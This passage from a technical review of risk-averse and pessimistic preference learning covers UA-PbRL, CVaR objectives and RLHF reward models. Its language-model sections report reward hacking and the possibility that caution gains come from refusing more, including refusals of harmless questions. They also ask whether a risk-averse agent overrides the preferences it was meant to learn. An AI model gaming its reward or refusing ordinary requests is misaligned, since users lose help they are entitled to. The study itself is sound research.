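| One number | 68.5 / 316.7 | not tested |
| Distribution, uniform prior | not tested | 44.4 / 252.4 |
| Distribution, learned prior | 53.2 / 230.8 | 21.8 / 113.6 |

With the learned prior, switching from the average to CVaR cuts violations by 59% in Ant and 51% in Swimmer. With CVaR, switching from the uniform prior to the learned one cuts them by 51% in Ant and 55% in Swimmer. The full method needs both parts, but without results for the average with the uniform prior, we can't work out how much each contributes on its own.

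The left-hand column shows that the reward model also has an effect unrelated to risk aversion. The risk-neutral version of UA-PbRL has 22% fewer violations than D-PbRL in Ant and 27% fewer in Swimmer. An agent that maximises the average return should ignore the width of a reward distribution, because noise with a mean of zero averages out, so the most likely reason is that the two reward models give different average rewards. The prior pulls the rewards of rarely compared segments towards zero, which could make a segment from the risky region that won its comparisons by luck less attractive.

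The learned prior may work in a similar way. It counts the comparisons twice, which narrows the exact posterior. The difference in standard deviation between a segment with one win and one loss and a segment with 19 of each shrinks from 0.82 to 0.66. An agent that avoided rarely compared segments because of their wider posteriors would have slightly less reason to avoid them, but the learned prior halved the violations in the experiments. This suggests that it acts mainly through the average rewards or the imperfect training of the reward network, rather than through the width of the posterior.

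Without the learned prior, UA-PbRL does no better than the risk-averse ensemble, ERS-PbRL. In Ant, it has 44.4 violations compared with 51.2 for ERS-PbRL, but this difference could be due to chance. In Swimmer, it has slightly more violations than ERS-PbRL (252.4 compared with 220.1).

### The missing comparison

The most important untested combination is a single reward number with a CVaR objective, because an agent trained this way could learn to avoid the noisy regions without a reward distribution. In those regions, similar actions in similar states lead to different next states, some worse than others. A distributional critic therefore learns a wide range of returns there, and a policy that maximises CVaR avoids those regions. UA-PbRL's critic learns from the same noisy transitions, so its agents might have taken the safer routes even with a single reward number.

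Results with given rewards show the effect of a CVaR objective by itself. When Ma and colleagues switched CODAC from the average return to CVaR, total violations over 100 episodes fell from 108.3 to 0 in Risky PointMass and from 936.0 to 347.8 in their version of Risky Ant. The 63% reduction in Ant is about as large as the 59% that UA-PbRL gets from the same switch. However, a critic can probably detect the rare penalties in those tasks more easily than it can detect noisy movement.

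*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which a simulated ant navigated a maze with random teleporters. Replacing the average with CVaR raised the ant's success rate from 38 ± 7% to 54 ± 16% over five seeds, and this did not require a distribution over rewards. The gain is uncertain, and the paper warns that CVaR can make agents too conservative.

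CODAC can maximise either CVaR or expected return, and Xu and colleagues do not state which they used for D-PbRL. If D-PbRL maximised CVaR, it would fill the empty cell, and its 68.5 violations in Ant, the most of any method, would be strong evidence that the reward distribution helps. But its high mean reward and many violations there are more typical of a risk-neutral agent.

ERS-PbRL comes closest to the missing comparison because it combines CVaR with a different kind of reward model. If it averages its five predictions before training the critic, it effectively uses a single reward number, and UA-PbRL's lead would be evidence in favour of the reward distribution, but the paper doesn't explain how ERS-PbRL combines the predictions. ERS-PbRL also takes its risk-averse objective from CODAC, whereas UA-PbRL uses the running threshold from Lim and Malik. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with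 Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) reports that methods measuring risk over the whole episode outperformed methods that apply a risk measure repeatedly, including a version of CODAC. Some of UA-PbRL's lead over ERS-PbRL could therefore come from its policy rule.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training UA-PbRL's reward model as usual but giving the critic the mean reward $\mu_t$ at each step instead of a random draw. The prior, the critic, the CVaR objective and the noisy transitions would stay the same. If violations in Ant remained near 22, the width of the reward distribution would have contributed nothing. If they rose towards 53, the level of the risk-neutral version, the width would explain most of the benefit of the CVaR objective. The code for UA-PbRL is public, and Ma and colleagues report that a CODAC run takes about ten hours on one graphics card, so even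 ten seeds would be feasible.

### Replications and later work

No other research group appears to have repeated these experiments or published results using UA-PbRL as a baseline. The results on all nine tasks point in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. But the tasks share the same code and researchers, and five of them use preference labels generated by a rule or a coin flip. An error or a favourable design choice could therefore affect many of the results at once.

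Later papers provide only indirect evidence. Ni and Lai cite UA-PbRL as a method for uncertain rewards, but in their experiments they compare their own algorithm with an unweighted version. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu also learn reward distributions and risk-aware policies from offline data, but their data are expert demonstrations rather than comparisons.

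Nabail and colleagues use reward uncertainty for the opposite purpose. Their online agent plans ahead with several learned models and adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward:

$$\mu^r(s,a)+\lambda_r\,\sigma^r(s,a)+\lambda_d\,\sigma^d(s,a),$$

where $\sigma^r$ and $\sigma^d$ are the uncertainties about the reward and about how the environment will respond. A similar bonus applies to the estimated value beyond the planning horizon. On simulated robot-arm tasks with automatically generated preferences, this agent learned from less experience on average than rivals without such a bonus. An online agent can check an uncertain reward with new comparisons, whereas UA-PbRL may avoid a harmless route indefinitely.

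## Do reward distributions make language models more cautious?

Xu and colleagues also tested UA-PbRL on language models. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and its next state is the text with that token added. The environment adds no randomness, so Hahami and colleagues treat the reward as the random quantity that matters. If a risk-averse language model behaves more cautiously, a noisy environment cannot be the reason, whereas it could be in the robot tasks.

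A language model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can lead to a good answer once and a bad one the next time. A method can therefore guard against uncertainty about how good an answer is, or against the bad answers the model occasionally produces.

### UA-PbRL on two language models

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 human comparisons that put safety first. They compared UA-PbRL, at a CVaR level of 0.1, with standard RLHF and with DPL, which they also combined with a risk-averse policy. For 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answer with the starting model's, giving safety priority over quality. The table shows each trained model's win rate and the corresponding number of wins.

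| Starting model | Standard RLHF | DPL | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 53.2% (149) | 60.7% (170) | 61.1% (171) |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3% (166) | 62.9% (176) | 65.7% (184) |

UA-PbRL beat DPL by eight prompts on Llama-3 and by one on TinyLlama, which could easily be chance. With independent samples, it would take about 2,200 prompts per method to distinguish a lead of 2.9 percentage points from chance. The leads over standard RLHF are larger, at 18 and 22 prompts. Neither is quite significant by itself, but if the two tests were independent, a combined lead this large would arise by chance only 1–2% of the time. Because every method answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but it still would not show how much the results vary between training runs. The paper gives no error bars for this test.

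Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the rarity of harmful sentences in the data, which makes their rewards uncertain, so a risk-averse model avoids them. But the researchers created some of this rarity by selecting the 10,000 comparisons to contain more safe answers than harmful ones. People also preferred the safer answers, whereas the labels in the mazes favoured the risky route. Even an ordinary reward model can therefore learn from these preferences that harmful answers are bad. A better test would use data in which harmful answers are common but people still prefer the safe ones. If UA-PbRL relies on harmful answers being rare, its lead over standard RLHF should shrink on such data.

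More frequent refusals could also explain the gain. Xu and colleagues mention an "increase in evasive responses", and their only example is a refusal. When asked how to forge passports, the standard RLHF model listed methods, while the UA-PbRL model declined and suggested asking on Quora or Reddit. Declining was right in this case, but a model that refused every request could also do well on this test, because all the prompts came from harm categories and the judge put safety first. Counting refusals on harmless prompts would show whether UA-PbRL had learned to recognise harmful requests or just to refuse more often.

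### Quantile Reward Models

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes an earlier method that learns reward distributions from numerical scores as well as from choices. The datasets score answers on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. A frozen Llama-3 reward model with 8 billion parameters turns each prompt and answer into a list of features. For each attribute, 19 linear models predict the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95. They are trained with the same kind of asymmetric loss as a distributional critic.

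A second network, called a gating network, reads only the prompt and decides how much each attribute matters. Its weights $g_m$ add up to one, and the quantiles of the final reward are

$$Q(u)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(u).$$

Dorka trains the gating network on ordinary comparisons, with the mean of this distribution as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model.

Averaging quantiles does not produce a mixture of the attribute distributions, although Dorka calls the result one. Suppose an answer is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and each attribute has a weight of one half. A mixture would have two peaks, at 0 and 1, but the formula gives 0.5 at every quantile, so the result has no spread. The method can therefore represent varied scores on one attribute, but it cannot represent a conflict between attributes like the one DPL detected between helpfulness and harmlessness.

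To make a policy risk-averse, Dorka replaces the reward with an exponential utility,

$$U=\mathbb E\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

which falls steeply as rewards get lower. With $\lambda=4$, an answer with a certain reward of 0.5 has a utility of −0.14. An answer with an equal chance of 0 or 1 has the same mean reward, but its utility is −0.51.

Dorka trained one policy on this utility and another on the mean reward. The risk-averse policy had higher rewards at the 0.05 to 0.25 quantiles and a similar mean. However, the same reward model was used to train and score the policies, so the result shows that training improved the predicted lower tail, but not that people would find fewer answers terrible. The only outside check tested the reward model's average scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences. The model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model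 that predicts one number per attribute.

### One formula for several kinds of pessimism

Once a reward model gives each answer a distribution $p$, training still needs one number per answer. Hahami and colleagues derive such a number by imagining an adversary who can replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$. The adversary pays for the change in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $Q$ from $p$, so the pessimistic score is

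$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

A small $\beta$ makes large changes cheap and the score more pessimistic. To find the minimum, define the distribution $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the expression in braces gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z.$$

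The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $Q=Q^*$. The adversary's best choice is therefore $Q^*$, which shifts probability towards low rewards, and the score is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

In finance, this is called the *entropic risk measure*. Three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores follow from it. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the adversary can change nothing and the score becomes the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score becomes the lowest in the ensemble. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the mean minus a penalty on the variance.

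Suppose ten reward models score an answer, with eight giving it 1 and two giving it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact pessimistic score | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At $\beta=0.5$, the adversary raises the weight on the two low-scoring models from 20% to 93%. The average reward falls to −0.86, the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.63, and the total is −0.23. The variance formula isn't pessimistic enough here because it doesn't account for the outliers all being low. At $\beta=0.1$ it is far too pessimistic, since its value of −2.60 is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which changes the formula's last two values to −0.11 and −2.96. They still recommend the variance formula as the default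 for small ensembles, which give poor estimates of a distribution's finer shape.

When $\lambda=1/\beta$, Dorka's utility ranks individual answers in the same order as the exact score, because one is an increasing function of the other. The two still differ during training because the utility gives more weight to improving very bad answers.

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself require a pessimistic score. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic score, $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by averaging over the uncertain reward in a Bayesian model of good behaviour. For the ten reward models at $\beta=0.5$, this score is 0.89, well above the mean. The argument for the pessimistic score assumes that a policy will learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The paper is purely theoretical, so evidence for this assumption has to come from experiments by others.

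### Pessimism against reward hacking

Training a policy to maximise a learned reward tends to produce answers that exploit errors in that reward, which is called *reward hacking*. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the learned reward kept rising during training, while the score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for real quality, first rose and then fell. A higher learned reward therefore cannot show that pessimism helps.

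*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a simple example to argue for pessimism. One answer has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but its estimate is much less certain. Standard RLHF still picks the first answer, as does direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A pessimistic method would pick the second.

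Three groups tested pessimism with a measure of quality other than the training reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each reasoning problem, used a reward model to select one, and checked whether it was correct. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the developers of UA-PbRL) compared generated summaries with human-written ones. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot and had GPT-4o-mini compare the chatbot's answers with GPT-4o's.

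| Experiment | Measure of quality | Ordinary reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, GSM8K (school mathematics) | correct answers, best of 512 | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | correct answers, best of 512 | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | correct answers, best of 512 | 1.7% | 11.0% |
| Xu, Kang and colleagues, summaries | wins against human-written summaries | 32.0% | 39.2% |
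| Sun and colleagues, chatbot | wins against GPT-4o, at the best point in training | 49.1% | 54.7% |

Correctness is the most reliable of these measures because whether a final answer is right doesn't depend on how flattering its style is. On GSM8K, accuracy with the ordinary reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% as the number of candidate answers grew to 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

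Yu and colleagues penalize unusual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error should be large for unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. But choosing the answer with the smallest error, without using the reward, gave 80.3% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH-500 and 22.1% on BigBench-Hard. On the last two, this beat combining the reward and the penalty. Much of the gain therefore came from preferring typical answers over a poor reward model's choices, so the tests provide less evidence about how to use a more reliable reward model.

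Xu, Kang and colleagues make the reward model itself pessimistic, without giving it a distribution. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model $r$ to minimise

$$V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathcal L(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ samples several answers and returns the one that $r$ scores highest, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, and $V_r$ is a policy's average score under $r$. The first two terms lower the scores of answers from $\pi_r$ relative to those from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The loss $\mathcal L(r)$ keeps the scores consistent with people's recorded choices, so a score can stay high only if those choices support it.

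To limit reward hacking, RLHF usually penalises a language model for moving far from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Xu, Kang and colleagues were able to drop this penalty by using PET. Their policy moved far from the data and still performed well. On a film review task where the true reward was known, it scored significantly higher on that reward than rival methods did. This suggests that distance from the reference model is a crude measure of risk, because some unusual answers are good.

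### A distribution that penalises overlap

The method of Sun and colleagues is closer to UA-PbRL. Their reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, and the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\right],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\big).$$

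Training with this loss tends to narrow the distributions when the model predicts a choice correctly and widen them when it gets one wrong. The model can therefore learn a spread from conflicting labels, as it can with DPL but not with UA-PbRL's squared error.

Sun and colleagues do not penalise the standard deviation itself. Their measure of uncertainty, $u$, is how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, on average. For two normal distributions whose means differ by $d$ and whose variances add up to $v$, the overlap is

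$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\;e^{-d^2/(4v)},$$

and the policy maximises $\mu-\lambda u$, with $\lambda=10$.

The overlap does not always rise with uncertainty. Suppose all other answers have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an answer with a mean of 4, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the overlap from 0.14 to 0.52, as intended. For an answer with a mean of 0, the same increase lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.77, so the less certain answer gets the smaller penalty. The penalty is also smaller for answers whose mean is far from the others, whether above or below. With a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a mean of −4 scores −5.4, while one with a mean of 0 scores −10.

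More overlap also doesn't necessarily mean that the data is unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues found more overlap on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese answers than on ordinary chat, and took this as evidence that their model detects a lack of data. But overlap would also rise if the model gave all Japanese answers nearly the same mean reward, even if each answer's distribution was narrow.

In training, the method nevertheless worked better than the alternatives. Its win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps, compared with 49.1% after 640 steps for the ordinary reward model. Using the lowest score from an ensemble of five reward models as the reward gave a peak of 50.3%. These peaks were picked from results on the test prompts, so they are somewhat optimistic for every method, and the judge was a language model rather than a person. Penalising the standard deviation worked less well than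 penalising the overlap. Using a random draw from the distribution as the reward, as UA-PbRL does when it trains its critic, also worked less well, which is to be expected when the policy maximises the average reward.

Sun and colleagues also give two harmless questions that the policy trained on the ordinary reward model refused to answer and the policy trained with the penalty answered normally. This is the opposite of what the UA-PbRL example might suggest. If a reward model overrates refusals, refusing can be a form of reward hacking, and pessimism may then reduce it. Two examples are too few to establish how often this happens, but they are a reason to count refusals of harmless requests as well as dangerous ones when measuring caution.

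Two other papers add less evidence about language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports substantially less over-optimisation with a reward model that represents uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, but only in grid worlds and simulated robots.

### Guarding against the model's own bad answers

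Risk aversion can also apply to the randomness in how a model chooses tokens. Risk-Averse RLHF gives each answer a single reward and maximises the CVaR of the rewards across the answers that the model produces for a prompt. It needs a separate model for each risk level $\alpha$. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method by training one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. Liu and colleagues report that this model performs about as well as models trained for individual risk levels, and that feeding $\alpha$ into the model's parameters controls risk more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

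In theory, though, the setting should have no effect on a sufficiently flexible model. The method includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model in each answer's reward:

$$G(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The policy with the highest average $G$ makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which makes $G$ the same for every answer. For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. This policy gives the first answer 73% of the time, and $G$ is 0.62 for both. Because $G$ is constant, its CVaR equals its mean at every level. Any other policy has a CVaR no higher than its own mean, which is no higher than this policy's mean, so no other policy can do better at any $\alpha$. Any differences between risk levels must therefore come from the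 limits of the model or its training. An uncertain reward is different, because $G$ would vary even if the model always gave the same answer.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) controls the whole distribution of harm instead of one tail average. It requires that, at every level of harm, the trained model's answers exceed that level no more often than the reference model's. The paper reports that this method produces less harmful answers than methods that limit only the average harm, with competitive helpfulness.

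Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, guard against something else again, namely drift from the reference model. Their method extends a version of DPO that measures drift at every token. Where that version averages the log-ratio of the two models' token probabilities, theirs applies a risk measure such as CVaR:

$$D=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

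where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $z$ is a possible next token and $\Phi$ is the risk measure. Drift is a cost, so a cautious $\Phi$ should emphasise its high values. The paper's definitions instead require a concave measure, which is cautious about rewards, while its explanation of the loss describes a convex one, which is cautious about costs. The experiments with film reviews used CVaR settings from 0.95 to 0.99. If these are the fractions of outcomes averaged, the measure is close to the ordinary mean.

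Most of the paper's results concern the training objective. The method achieved similar or better reward accuracy with less drift. Reward accuracy is how often the trained model's own implied reward ranks the preferred answer higher. On AlpacaEval, a more independent test that compares models' answers to general instructions, its win rate was 55.7% after adjusting for answer length, compared with 52.2% for the corresponding token-level method without a risk measure and 44.7% for DPO. But the paper names two different opponents for this test, an open 12-billion-parameter model and GPT-4. The open model is more plausible because the trained models had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

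## Whose attitude to risk should the agent have?

In the Gridworlds and PointMazes, 60% of the labels that compare the two routes favour the risky one, yet Xu and colleagues count it as a success when the agent avoids that route. The argument for this caution is that any one crossing of the risky region appears in few comparisons, so its estimated reward could be wrong. Wrongly taking the risky route could also be worse than wrongly avoiding it. The robot in the yard loses one point per trip on average if it avoids the short route needlessly, but it could lose far more if it takes that route because its reward model underestimates the harm of getting stuck.

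The argument against a risk-averse agent is that it overrides the preference it was meant to learn. Each crossing appears in few comparisons, but the route as a whole appears in many. If the labels came from people instead of a weighted coin flip, there would be little doubt that most people preferred the risky route, and the agent would be imposing a risk attitude that no one had expressed.

The designer can fix the agent's attitude to risk, the agent can infer it from people's choices, or the agent can guard against a range of plausible attitudes.

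### A level fixed by the designer

Xu and colleagues take the first approach and set the CVaR level to 0.1 in the mazes and navigation tasks. In the yard example, getting stuck scores 60 points less than a successful short crossing, and the long route scores 7 less. If the short route fails with probability $p\le\alpha$, its CVaR is $10-60p/\alpha$, so the agent takes the long route whenever $p$ exceeds $7\alpha/60$. It therefore accepts a failure rate of up to 11.7% at level 1, 5.8% at 0.5, and 1.2% at 0.1. Designers could ask people what failure rate they would accept, which is easier to answer than a question about $\alpha$.

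*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two roles for an agent. A *proxy* represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to achieve good outcomes, so its developer should set the attitude or limit it tightly. The paper illustrates the effect of risk attitudes with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value a popular restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one and think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant, where a table is certain. A proxy that knew only their values and beliefs could not serve both.

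The right attitude also depends on whom the agent decides for, which Thoma (2022) calls the "moral proxy problem" in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) summarises the argument and contrasts the perspective of one individual with that of everyone affected by many such agents. In the delivery robot example, the same risk level favours the long route for a customer with one parcel and the short route for a company that runs 10,000 trips with independent failures. For the customer, the short route has a CVaR at 0.1 of −50, and the long route returns 3. For the company, the total return on the short route averages 40,000 with a standard deviation of 1,800, so its CVaR at 0.1 is about 36,800, compared with 30,000 for the long route.

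Averaging over many trips reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a mistake in the reward model, because all 10,000 trips share that mistake. A company that doesn't mind occasional failures could still have good reason to be cautious about a poorly tested reward model.

### One choice, two explanations

A proxy has to learn its user's risk attitude, and one choice between a gamble and a sure thing isn't enough to identify it. Suppose Ann and Ben both know the short route fails 10% of the time, and both choose the long one. Ann judges options by their average but values getting stuck at −110. Ben values it at −50 but judges options by their CVaR at 0.5. Both score the short route at −2 and the long route at 3.

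Changing the failure rate doesn't necessarily distinguish Ann from Ben. For any failure rate $p$ up to 50%, both score the short route at $10-120p$, so they make the same choice every time. Two other kinds of comparison do distinguish them.

| Comparison | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Short route with 10% failures, or long route | long (−2 against 3) | long (−2 against 3) |
| Short route with 5% failures, or long route | short (4 against 3) | short (4 against 3) |
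| Certainly getting stuck, or arriving 80 minutes late | late (−110 against −70) | stuck (−50 against −70) |
| First comparison again, but with a gate that is open on 80% of days | long (7.6 against 8.6) | short (7.6 against 7.2) |

The third comparison contains no risk, so it measures value alone. It assumes that each minute of delay subtracts one point from the 10 points for a successful short crossing. In the fourth comparison, the robot drives through the gate when it is open, for a return of 10, and takes the chosen route on other days. The gate improves both options in the same way, so someone who averages values should not change their choice, but Ben changes his because the worst half of his outcomes now includes many good days.

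Confusing value with risk attitude can make an agent more cautious than the person it serves. If a learner assumes that Ben judges options by their average outcome, it infers that he values getting stuck at −110. Suppose it then trains a policy for CVaR at 0.5 because Ben has said that he dislikes risk. His dislike of risk now affects the policy twice, through both the reward and the objective. As a result, the policy avoids the short route at any failure rate above 2.9%, while Ben accepts up to 5.8%.

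### Learning with prospect theory

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested whether a learner could avoid this confusion by including the risk attitude in its model of human choice. They represent each outcome $o_i$ of an action by features $\phi(o_i)$ and give the features weights $\theta$. If outcome $o_i$ has probability $p_i$, the *expected utility* of action $A$ is

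$$V_{\mathrm{EU}}(A)=\sum_i p_i\,\theta^\top\phi(o_i).$$

The alternative is *cumulative prospect theory* (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point $c$ and distorts both their values and their probabilities:

$$V_{\mathrm{CPT}}(A)=\sum_i \pi_i\,v\big(\theta^\top\phi(o_i)-c\big),\qquad v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{a}&x\ge 0,\\-\lambda(-x)^{b}&x<0.\end{cases}$$

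With $\lambda>1$, a loss counts more than a gain of the same size. The decision weights $\pi_i$ come from the function

$$w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}},$$

which exaggerates small probabilities when $\gamma<1$. The weight of a gain is $w$ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ of the chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Either value then enters the Bradley-Terry model in place of the summed reward.

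One simulated user has parameters that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992, with $a=b=0.88$, $\lambda=2.25$, and probability exponents of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (They estimated the exponents for a different weighting function.) With a reference point of 0, this user treats the 10% chance of getting stuck as 17% and the loss of 50 as a loss of about 70. The user therefore values the short route at −6.0 and the long route at 2.6, and chooses the long one, even though the short one has the higher expected utility.

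The same user sometimes seeks risk. They prefer a 1% chance of winning 100, which they value at 4.5, to a sure gain of 1, which they value at 1. They also prefer a 50% chance of losing 10 (−7.9) to a sure loss of 5 (−9.3). CVaR cannot represent these choices at any level, because it never ranks a gamble above a sure return equal to the gamble's average. An agent that copied people's risk attitudes would therefore not always be cautious.

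Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. In each scene, the robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran 50 random simulations of each action and recorded five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and collisions. Simulated users then compared the actions, one using expected utility, one using CPT with the 1992 parameters, and one using CPT with stronger distortions. The researchers trained an expected-utility learner and a CPT learner on each user's choices, with five random seeds. The CPT learner estimated the feature weights and the risk parameters together.

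Each learner did best when it matched the simulated user. With the expected-utility user, the expected-utility learner chose better actions in new scenes, probably because the CPT learner had extra parameters to estimate. With both CPT users, the CPT learner did substantially better and kept improving with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner levelled off at a higher error.

The experiment had no human subjects, so it shows what happens if people follow CPT but doesn't test whether they do when they judge robots. It also measured success by the quality of the chosen actions. Ann and Ben show that two learners can make the same choices while disagreeing about values, so good choices don't prove that the CPT learner separated value from risk attitude correctly. Fifty simulations per action can also easily miss the rare accidents that motivate the method. If an action causes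 a collision 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that none of its 50 simulations contains one.

### Questions that reveal a risk attitude

A learner can also design its own comparisons, instead of using a given set as Tung and colleagues' learners did. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, infer a person's cost function and risk measure together. In each round, the learner sets the probabilities of the outcomes that follow each action, and the person picks the best action. In the simplest case, where the costs are already known, the person in effect chooses the more acceptable of two random losses.

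The method starts from a finite list of candidates, each pairing a cost function with a risk measure. The risk measures are weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, including the ordinary mean. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, any two different candidates imply different choices on at least one question. The gate question is an example for Ann and Ben. Each answer shifts weight away from candidates under which the person's choice would have been poor, but doesn't rule them out, so one careless answer need not ruin the result. Randomly chosen questions eventually identify the right candidate, but in simulations, questions designed to separate the remaining candidates did so much faster.

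The proof requires the true attitude to be on the list, and a list of only CVaR levels would probably leave out most people's attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a well-known test by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
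| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people choose A and D. If $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ are the values of the three prizes, preferring A to B under expected utility requires

$$0.11\,u_1 > 0.01\,u_0+0.10\,u_5,$$

and preferring D to C requires the opposite. No values can explain both choices, so a learner that treats every dislike of risk as a difference in value must get at least one of them wrong.

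CVaR at a single level also can't explain both choices. Above level 0.9, it leads to the same contradiction. At lower levels it ranks A above B, but it ranks C either above D or equal to it. A mixture of the mean and CVaR, like the one in PG-BROIL, can explain both choices. With a weight of 0.1 on the mean and 0.9 on CVaR at level 0.1, A, B, C and D are worth $1 million, $949,000, $11,000 and $50,000.

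Designers of an offline agent could ask people questions about lotteries before training, since answering them doesn't require a robot to move. But Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices do not predict actual choices, and that different elicitation methods give inconsistent results. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the abstract of a talk on Thoma's work, adds that people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large stakes. This inconsistency is irrational under expected utility theory, but the theory does not identify which of the attitudes should change. Designers using Cheng and colleagues' method may be safest asking about stakes close to those the agent will face.

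### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

In ordinary preference-based learning, people compare clips instead of lotteries, and each clip shows only one way that events could have turned out. A judge of outcomes asks how well the trip went, as the summed-reward model assumes. A judge of decisions asks whether taking that route was wise, as in the regret model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define the regret of a segment as

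$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the average return of the best policy from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a_t$ and then follows the best policy. Luck does not affect regret, because both terms are averages over the possible outcomes.

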